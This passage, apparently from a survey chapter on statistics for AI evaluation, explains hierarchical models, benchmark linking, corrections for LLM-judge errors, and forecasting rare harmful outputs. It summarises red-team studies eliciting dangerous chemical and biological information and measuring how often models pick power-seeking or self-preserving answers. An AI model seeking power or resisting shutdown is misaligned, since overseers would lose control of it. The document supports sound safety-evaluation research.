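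### Partial pooling when data are scarce

Hierarchical models are most attractive when each result is expensive. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for this situation. They note that a single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, and they aim to support sound conclusions even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They use partial pooling, which uses related results to inform each estimate, as the Xbox survey did with similar groups of voters.

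Suppose a model solves 9 of 10 tasks on one hacking topic, and its average across many other topics is 60%. Reporting 90% would ignore the possibility of luck, while reporting 60% would ignore the topic's own result. Partial pooling gives a weighted average of the two, in which the topic's own score has a weight of about

τ²/(τ² + *e*²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true success rates across topics and *e* is the standard error of the topic's own score. If τ is 10 points and *e* is 15.5, the weight is 0.29 and the pooled estimate is 69%. With 90 successes in 100 tasks, the weight rises to 0.81 and the estimate to 84%.

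Pooling reduces error on average over many topics, because extreme scores from small samples are often due to luck. But safety evaluators are often looking for the exceptions. If the model really is unusually good at this kind of hacking, pooling hides much of the danger until the evaluator collects more data on the topic.

With so few data, the answer also depends heavily on τ, which is hard to estimate from a handful of topics. Bayesian models such as those in HiBayES combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Luettgau and colleagues' first example uses a prior under which success rates in different domains typically differ from their average by about 0.1 or less in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The two domains were actually 1.8 apart in log-odds. With thousands of items, the data outweighed the prior, but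 with ten items per domain the prior would have pulled both scores almost all the way to their average, giving stable but badly wrong estimates. In response to the general worry about priors, Luettgau and colleagues say that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them, and recommend checking what a prior implies before using it.

The example used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and at 84% for reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. With this many items, conventional 95% intervals would be almost the same, at 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues call the conventional standard errors overconfident because they were much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals, but comparing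 standard errors with 95% intervals is not a fair comparison.

The two methods disagree more about overall performance. Averaging over all items gives about 78%, because most items test reasoning, while the hierarchical model's estimate lies midway between the coding and reasoning scores. Luettgau and colleagues say that 78% overestimates overall performance. This is true if coding and reasoning should count equally, but whether they should is a decision about what quantity to estimate. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the domain scores would also correct the imbalance, but doubt that this would give a reliable standard error.

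A second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model and ordinary significance tests found similar differences. The third example is closer to the expensive tests that motivated the framework. It covered four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per model on each task and 11,650 attempts in total. On most tasks, models passed either every attempt or none. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted this pattern better than one that did not. In such data almost all the variance is between tasks, so repeated attempts add little to an estimate of generalized accuracy.

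UK AISI's *HiBayES*, the institute's summary of the work, says that reliable evaluation with smaller datasets could reduce the data needed and potentially the cost. These examples only partly support that, since the smallest benchmark in the first two had 257 items. The framework's rule for equivalence would also be risky with small samples. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With few data, an interval might run from 10% to 90% and contain almost any narrower interval, so the rule could call two models equivalent when there are too few data to compare them.

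The framework is more helpful for decisions that depend on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned when a model scores above 25%, and point out that scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should not lead to opposite conclusions. If a model solves 22 of 100 items, a simple calculation gives roughly a one-in-four chance that its true rate is above 25%. That probability is more useful to a decision-maker than knowing only that the model scored below the threshold.

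### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

Item response models require a difficulty for each item, and estimating it usually means getting answers to every new item from many AI models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tried to avoid this step. They used answers from 172 language models to 217,268 questions in 22 datasets, some of which test safety. A language model turned the text of each question into a list of numbers, and a linear formula predicted the question's difficulty from those numbers. The method is "amortized" because the formula is fitted once and then used for all later questions.

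Truong and colleagues evaluated the predictions using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The predicted difficulties did about as well as those estimated from actual answers.

They also showed why difficulty matters by scoring a model on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of each dataset, with 100 questions per subset. The average score changed with the subset's difficulty, while the Rasch model's estimates stayed close to the ability estimated from the full dataset. This would help evaluators who have to compare models on different questions, such as hospitals that cannot share patient data.

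Truong and colleagues also report that choosing each question to match the model's estimated ability cut the number of questions needed for a reliable estimate by 53% on average and by up to 86%. They tested this on simulated test-takers whose answers followed the Rasch model exactly, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions of a chosen difficulty. The average gap between the requested difficulty and the difficulty of the generated question was 0.12 in training and 0.15 in testing, on the log-odds scale. But the generated question's difficulty was itself predicted from its text, so a small gap does not prove that the questions will be as hard for real AI models as intended. Results were weaker in a test with eight real models kept out of the fitting, where abilities estimated from original and generated questions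 had a correlation of about 0.81. Truong and colleagues want human experts to review generated questions for bias.

They also speculate that a question is difficult when a model has seen little similar text in training. If so, a question's difficulty can change while its wording, and therefore its predicted difficulty, stays the same. For example, a question about an obscure laboratory method would become easier for later models once someone had published a tutorial on it.

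### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks, because the old benchmarks become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use models that took several tests to link them. Their formula resembles the two-parameter model but applies to whole benchmarks:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which has the same role as an item's discrimination.

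An invented example with slopes of 1 shows how the link works. An old model scores 50% on an old test, and a new model scores 50% on a new test. They have no test in common, but a third model took both and scored 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Its capability is therefore 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so the new model is 3 units more capable than the old one.

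Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had taken only about seven of the benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Adding the same number to every *C* and every *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale's zero point, and they cannot determine its units either. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's interval then describes its position relative to those two.

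The index also shows why slopes matter. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 20 percentage points therefore doesn't mean the same thing on both benchmarks.

Linking lets researchers study trends that no single benchmark covers. In real data, Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation.

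The approach is cheap because it needs no new tests, but it makes three strong assumptions. First, enough models must have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. A new benchmark is only weakly linked to the others when few models have done well on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Second, the missing scores must follow the same curve as the recorded ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* gives an example of results missing by design. Newer models were tested on all 1,055 problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, while some older ones were tested on only 713. An item response model can handle this if it estimates the problems' difficulties well. It would work less well if developers published only the scores that flattered their models.

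Third, a model that links tests must have the same capability in each of them. This assumption is doubtful because much of the data came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, and weak elicitation of one model can make another look stronger. Suppose that in the invented case the third model had a poor scaffold on the new test and scored 12% instead of 27%. The new test would then seem 4 units harder than the old one instead of 3, and the new model's estimated capability would be one unit too high.

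### Does one ability fit AI systems?

The index gives each AI model a single number for its capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Capability on this scale also tracked METR's time horizons closely. But the exceptions followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse.

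Truong and colleagues got a similar result with individual questions. The AUC on answers left out of the fitting rose from 0.83 with one ability per AI model to 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly, using results from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. It compared six theories of how abilities might explain the results on six benchmarks. A single general ability gave an AUC of 0.90, and adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised it to 0.95. Six unrelated abilities without a general one also reached 0.95, but explained the correlations between benchmarks much less well. A more complicated theory, with a general ability and correlated specific ones, matched those correlations best but had an AUC of only 0.77, a sign that it had fitted quirks of the data.

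The evidence therefore best supports the view that models have a strong general ability plus specific ones. This helps anyone tracking overall progress. But a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do one dangerous thing also needs to measure the specific ability, and scores on other benchmarks provide little evidence about it.

A single scale may also be inadequate for comparing AI models with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch's data and replaces the single scale with four skills, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups.

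Hardy and colleagues also found that, under every theory they tried, some items remained correlated after they had accounted for the abilities, perhaps because the items were near-duplicates or shared a format. Item response models usually assume there is no such correlation. If 100 items form 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 items carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error in the first row of the earlier table would then be 6.8 points instead of 4.6.

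The AI models aren't independent either, because many entries on the leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few original models. Treating thousands of rows as independent can make the estimates look more precise than they are and bias them towards the most copied families.

### Errors that every item shares

All these tools describe how AI models perform on a population of similar items under the same elicitation. They can separate a model's ability from the test's difficulty because different models took the same items, but they can't detect an error that affects every item alike.

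Suppose poor instructions lower one model's ability, θ, by δ on every item. Its results then depend on (θ − δ) − *b*, so the analyst can estimate θ − δ but not θ or δ separately. If the instructions lower every model's ability by δ, the expression can also be written as θ − (*b* + δ), which describes more able models facing harder items. Adding more models and items of the same kind would not show which description is right.

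Partial pooling has the same limitation. If a model's scores on ten hacking topics are all about 20 points too low, so is their average, and pooling moves each score towards that average.

When weak elicitation lowers a score, a narrower interval can be more misleading. Suppose the score drops by 5 points. With the earlier variances and 100 items, the usual 95% interval would have about an 81% chance of including the rate that better elicitation could reach. With 400 items, the interval would be half as wide and the chance would fall to about 41%. Narrowing the interval with a mixed model instead of more items would have the same effect.

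The solution is to collect data in which the elicitation varies. In the GAIA example, Luettgau and colleagues ran two of the four models at several levels of reasoning effort and included effort in the statistical model. This let them estimate how much effort helped at each level of task difficulty. More effort improved performance for some models.

Scaffolds need the same treatment. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, an agent benchmark tests a model and a scaffold together, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. If every developer tests its own model in its own scaffold, no analysis can separate their contributions. If evaluators run several models in each of several scaffolds, a hierarchical model can use partial pooling to estimate both contributions from fewer runs, but only for the scaffolds tested.

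## Can a few careful human labels correct many automatic grades?

Grading errors, like weak elicitation, can affect every item in a test, but they are easier to measure because a person can read the same response and check the grade. Language models grade far more cheaply than human experts, so evaluators can use an automatic grader for most responses and have experts carefully grade a small sample. These expert grades, called reference labels, show how often the automatic grader is wrong and in which direction.

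### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the requests in a test. The grader flags 80% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). Among 10,000 answers, it flags 160 of the 200 harmful ones, but also 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The reported violation rate is therefore 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and it would stay near 6.5% with a million answers. In general,

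reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives 0.015/0.75, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. The correction requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which can be estimated from reference labels but not from the automatic grades alone.

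Those two rates are also estimates. If experts label 200 harmless answers, the standard error of the specificity is about 1.5 points, which adds about 2 points of error to the corrected rate. If experts instead labelled 200 random answers and no grader was used, the standard error would be about 1 point. In this example, the correction saves labels only if evaluators can reuse the error rates for other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that evaluations with automatic graders typically omit confidence intervals, so readers may not notice this added error.

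Reusing an old correction on a new model is risky. Suppose the grader's specificity falls to 93% on a new model that also has a true violation rate of 2%. The measured rate is then 8.5%, which the old correction reduces to only 4.6%. The new model looks more than twice as dangerous as the old one, although the two are equally safe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing models with attacks, gives a plausible cause for such a fall in specificity. Some attacks add strings of odd text to a request, and a model may respond with confused output that graders mistake for harmful content.

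An evaluator who knows only that the specificity is between 93% and 95% could report a range of 2.0% to 4.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more formal approach that builds the grader's error rates into the estimate as constraints and can let those rates differ between kinds of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere by labelling some responses from the model they are testing. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines those labels with the automatic grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a four-step version for yes-or-no grades.

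1. The automatic grader scores a large number, *N*, of responses.
2. The evaluators draw a random sample of *n* more responses, which both the grader and human experts score.
3. In that sample, the evaluators calculate the average difference between the human label and the automatic grade. This estimates the grader's bias.
4. They add that difference to the average automatic grade from the large set.

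If *g* is the automatic grade and *h* the human label, each equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

estimate = average of *g* over the *N* responses + average of (*h* − *g*) over the *n* responses

Suppose an automatic grader flags 10% of 10,000 responses. Human labels on a sample of 200 show that it missed six violations and raised four false alarms. It therefore undercounted by two in 200, or 1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 11%.

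The variance of the estimate is

Var(*g*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *g*)/*n*

while human labels alone would give Var(*h*)/*n*. The method therefore helps when the difference between human and automatic grades varies less than the human labels do. With a true violation rate of 10%, Var(*h*) is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the grader disagrees with the experts on 5% of responses, half of them missed violations and half false alarms, Var(*h* − *g*) is 0.05.

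| Method, with 200 human labels | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10,000 automatic grades | 1.6 points | about 350 |
| The same, tuned | 1.5 points | about 410 |

The tuned version starts from the average human label and adds a share of the information from the grader, about 71% in this case. The evaluators choose this share to minimise the variance. If the grades are useless, the best share is zero, and the result is the same as with human labels alone.

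The method removes the grader's bias, whatever its cause, as long as the labelled sample is random. Suppose the experts in this example labelled only responses that the grader had flagged. A quarter of those would be false alarms, so the formula would subtract 25 points from 10% and give an impossible violation rate of −15%. Reweighting the labels would raise the estimate to 7.5%, but this would still be too low because it would leave out the violations that the grader missed.

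### The factor-of-two limit

In the example, using the automatic grader made 200 human labels about as informative as 400. Dorner and colleagues showed that in an important class of cases, evaluators cannot expect more than this doubling, however many automatic grades they collect.

Their theorem applies when the grader agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. For a model that answers safely 90% of the time, the agreement rate must be between 50% and 90%. Under this condition, no unbiased method that combines random reference labels with the grades can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

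The proof has two parts. In the first, Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can be more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. That version multiplies the value of each label by at most

1/(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the human labels and the automatic grades. In the second part, they use calculus to show that *r*² cannot exceed one half under the condition.

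The second result also follows from counting errors, at least for graders whose flags are some use. Take 100 responses, of which 10 are violations. A grader with 90% agreement makes 10 errors. If it catches 8 violations and misses 2, its other 8 errors must be false alarms, so only half of its 16 flags are right. The numbers change with the number caught, but false alarms always equal or exceed the violations caught. In symbols,

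*r*² = (*π* − *v*)/(1 − *v*) × (*R* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

where *v* is the violation rate, *f* the share of responses flagged, *π* the share of flags that are right and *R* the sensitivity. The first fraction is at most *π*, which is at most one half, and the second is at most 1.

This is why a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a grader is useful. A grader that passed every response would also agree with the experts 90% of the time. The gain can also be far below the limit. If the grader in the earlier example disagreed with the experts on 10% of responses instead of 5%, with its errors still evenly split, 200 labels would be worth only about 250.

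The condition matters most for strong models. A new model may solve more problems than the grader can, and the grader may then mark correct answers as wrong. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case with two-choice questions, where the grader uses its own answers as the key. If every evaluated model correctly answers every question that the grader does, the grader marks each additional correct answer as a mistake, and the grades rank the models in reverse order. Reference labels can correct the ranking, but in this case the grades raise the value of each label by at most 12.5%.

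Very safe models also meet the condition, even if the grader is more capable in general, because the condition requires only that violations are no more common than grading errors. In the Rogan–Gladen example, the grader was wrong on 5.3% of answers and the model gave unsafe answers 2% of the time. With unlimited automatic grades, 200 human labels would be as informative as about 244 human labels alone.

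Dorner and colleagues used real results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, to estimate the possible gain. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but better graders don't remove the limit if the models they grade also improve.

Evaluators can exceed the limit when grading is much easier than the task. If the grader makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the bound rises to a factor of four. This looser bound applies to the first example of prediction-powered inference, where the grader erred on 5% of responses and the model on 10%. Dorner and colleagues also tried replacing yes-or-no grades with the grader's stated probabilities. This helped, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger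 than the grader.

### Sharing labels between models

The limit applies to evaluators whose only information about the grader's errors on a new model comes from the new labels. Those who reuse old error rates can save more labels, provided the rates still hold. Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the grader.

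| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

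With shared error rates, the correction made both comparisons worse, and in biology it confidently ranked the weaker model first. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of grader quality known as Youden's J, so a poor grader magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In the earlier example, J was 0.75, and a 2-point fall in specificity moved the corrected rate by 2.6 points. With a J of 0.3, the same fall would have moved it by 6.5 points. In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the grader could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

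Prediction-powered inference did best overall, although its interval for biology did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and distrusting shared error rates if J differs between models. That check requires human labels for every model, which reduces the amount of labelling saved by sharing error rates. It can also miss cases where the shared correction fails, as it did in mathematics, where the measured difference in J was compatible with zero.

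### Corrections without reference labels

Some analysts try to remove a grader's bias without any human labels. When a grader compares pairs of answers and tends to prefer elaborate ones, a common method is to fit a statistical model with a quality score for each answer and a term for the grader's preference, then discard that term. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons cannot separate quality from this preference. Raising the quality score of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the preference term by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. In 48 sets of real comparisons, all such adjustments fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

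The correction therefore depends on elaborate answers being no better than terse ones. When Xu and colleagues built a test in which this was true, the correction raised the share of best answers that five cheap graders found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On other datasets, where longer answers tended to be better, it made the results worse. Xu and colleagues offer two solutions, both of which require some designed data. Evaluators can use a few trusted labels, ten or more in Xu and colleagues' tests, to check whether the correction improves accuracy. They can also show the grader terse and elaborate versions of the same content to see directly which it prefers.

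Adding more automatic graders is a weak substitute for human labels because graders tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine graders from seven model families and found that it did not meaningfully outperform its best single member on any dataset. If nine graders' errors have an average correlation of about 0.44, the panel provides only as much information as two independent graders.

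### Which grader, and whose labels?

Evaluators who have grades from several sources can analyse them together. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate how well the AI models performed and how the graders behaved at the same time. For pass-or-fail grades, a simple version would be

log-odds of a pass = model's performance + grader's leniency + bonus if both come from the same family

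The last term is there because, as the institute notes, some studies have found that graders favour models from their own family. Other versions handle ratings on a scale or counts of mistakes, and can be combined with the hierarchical models of the previous section. The analyst includes humans as another type of grader to estimate how much more lenient the automatic graders are. Without any human grades, the analyst could not tell whether all the graders were too lenient or the models were better.

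Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used a non-Bayesian model of this kind. He took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and checked whether four AI models recognised that information was missing. Confident answers counted as unsafe. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader, it rated 14% of its own answers unsafe, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three graders put the rate at 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 to third, behind Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 was safest and Gemini 3.5 Flash least safe under both gradings.

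Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab still found that graders tended to favour models from their own provider, but the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Testing more conversations would not remove this kind of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between graders adds variance that does not shrink as more items are tested.

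Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, also labelled 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician approved 52%, while the automatic graders approved 66% to 84%. When all four graders approved an answer, this clinician agreed only 74% of the time. The study is small, and some of its deletions left questions a model could still answer safely. When Afrasyab kept only the conversations he judged to lack necessary clinical information, the gap between graders and people grew.

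The more lenient clinician approved 70% of the same answers. GPT-5.5 approved 84% of all 200. Prediction-powered inference would correct that rate to about 52% using the stricter clinician's labels and 70% using the more lenient clinician's. More labels from both would make each estimate more precise, but the estimates would still differ because the clinicians applied different standards for an appropriate answer.

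## Can rare harmful behaviour be forecast from tests that seldom show it?

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 uses, a test of ordinary size will usually show no failures, however well it is graded. Evaluators then have to decide how much that result should reassure them.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

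upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Less strict targets need far fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time.

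Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to work out which claims a benchmark can support. Someone who thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% should become about 93% confident in the lower rate if the model responds safely to all 520 harmful requests in a benchmark. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise their confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to about 56%. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

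This assumes that the tests are independent. If 1,000 tests consist of 20 requests repeated 50 times each, and failure depends mainly on the request, the evaluators have only 20 independent observations and the bound is 14%. Published results often don't make clear whether the tests were independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic one counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Evaluators can't use either number directly in the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even less useful, since it may be a small number rounded down.

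The bound also applies only to the kind of use that the evaluators sampled, so the tests have to come from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tried to meet this condition by using data from earlier use to predict how often several new GPT-5 models would misbehave. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this success came from rates that hardly changed between models. The simulation was more accurate than simply reusing the old rate in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in 8 of the 11 where it changed by more.

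### Extrapolating from near misses

Even when a test produces no failures, some requests may have come much closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast what will happen at a larger scale. Its method has four steps.

1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to that query shows the harmful behaviour. Evaluators can sample many responses and count. If they are interested in one particular answer, they can instead read off the probability that the model assigns to it, which is much cheaper.
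2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in *n* should exceed is

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

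The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as floods and record temperatures. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth riskiest has 1 in 100,000, and the eight in between fall on the line. With natural logarithms, *a* is about −10.3 and *b* is about −29.8.

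| Query | Chance of failure per response |
|---|---|
| Riskiest in 100 (measured) | 0.001% |
| Riskiest in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| Riskiest in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.06% |
| Riskiest in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.28% |
| Riskiest in 10 million (forecast) | 2.3% |

If the model then answers ten million such queries once each, the riskiest 1% should cause about six failures. The zero-failure bound allowed up to 30,000. The forecast is much tighter because it uses measured probabilities instead of a count of failures, and because it assumes the line continues for four orders of magnitude beyond the data.

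### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write up to 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

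The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most forecasts were useful, but if the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, and they made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

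In most of these tests, "failure" meant one specific harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

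A later test on real users' messages produced worse forecasts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used messages marked as toxic in a public dataset of chatbot conversations to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The earlier forecasts may have been better because Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from a single set of instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than messages from thousands of real people.

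Schwarzer and Niekum also identified the sources of error. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the true tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare and risky kind of query, the forecast is too low. They also point out an identification problem. If scores on common queries carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed.

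Their remedy was to split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, use results on the first to forecast the worst results on the second, and train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60, while statistically recalibrating the forecast cut it by a factor of less than 6. The training also made the worst cases safer. But the collection has to contain the rare kind of task, so somebody still has to find or write it.

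### Making rare outputs common

Another line of research estimates small probabilities directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text of a specified kind to three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next one. They ran each model on about four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

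They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then gives each result a weight to undo the distortion:

estimate = (1/*n*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the samples that show the event

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of sample *x* under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new one. Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of the event without searching for examples of it. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real cases into over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition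 than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it might still work when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and were less impressed with importance sampling, which often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. The original study had dealt with zeros by rescaling each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones, just as a one-in-a-million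 event can be treated as six successive one-in-ten events. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation could do best because it erred on the cautious side, which a safety evaluator might reasonably prefer.

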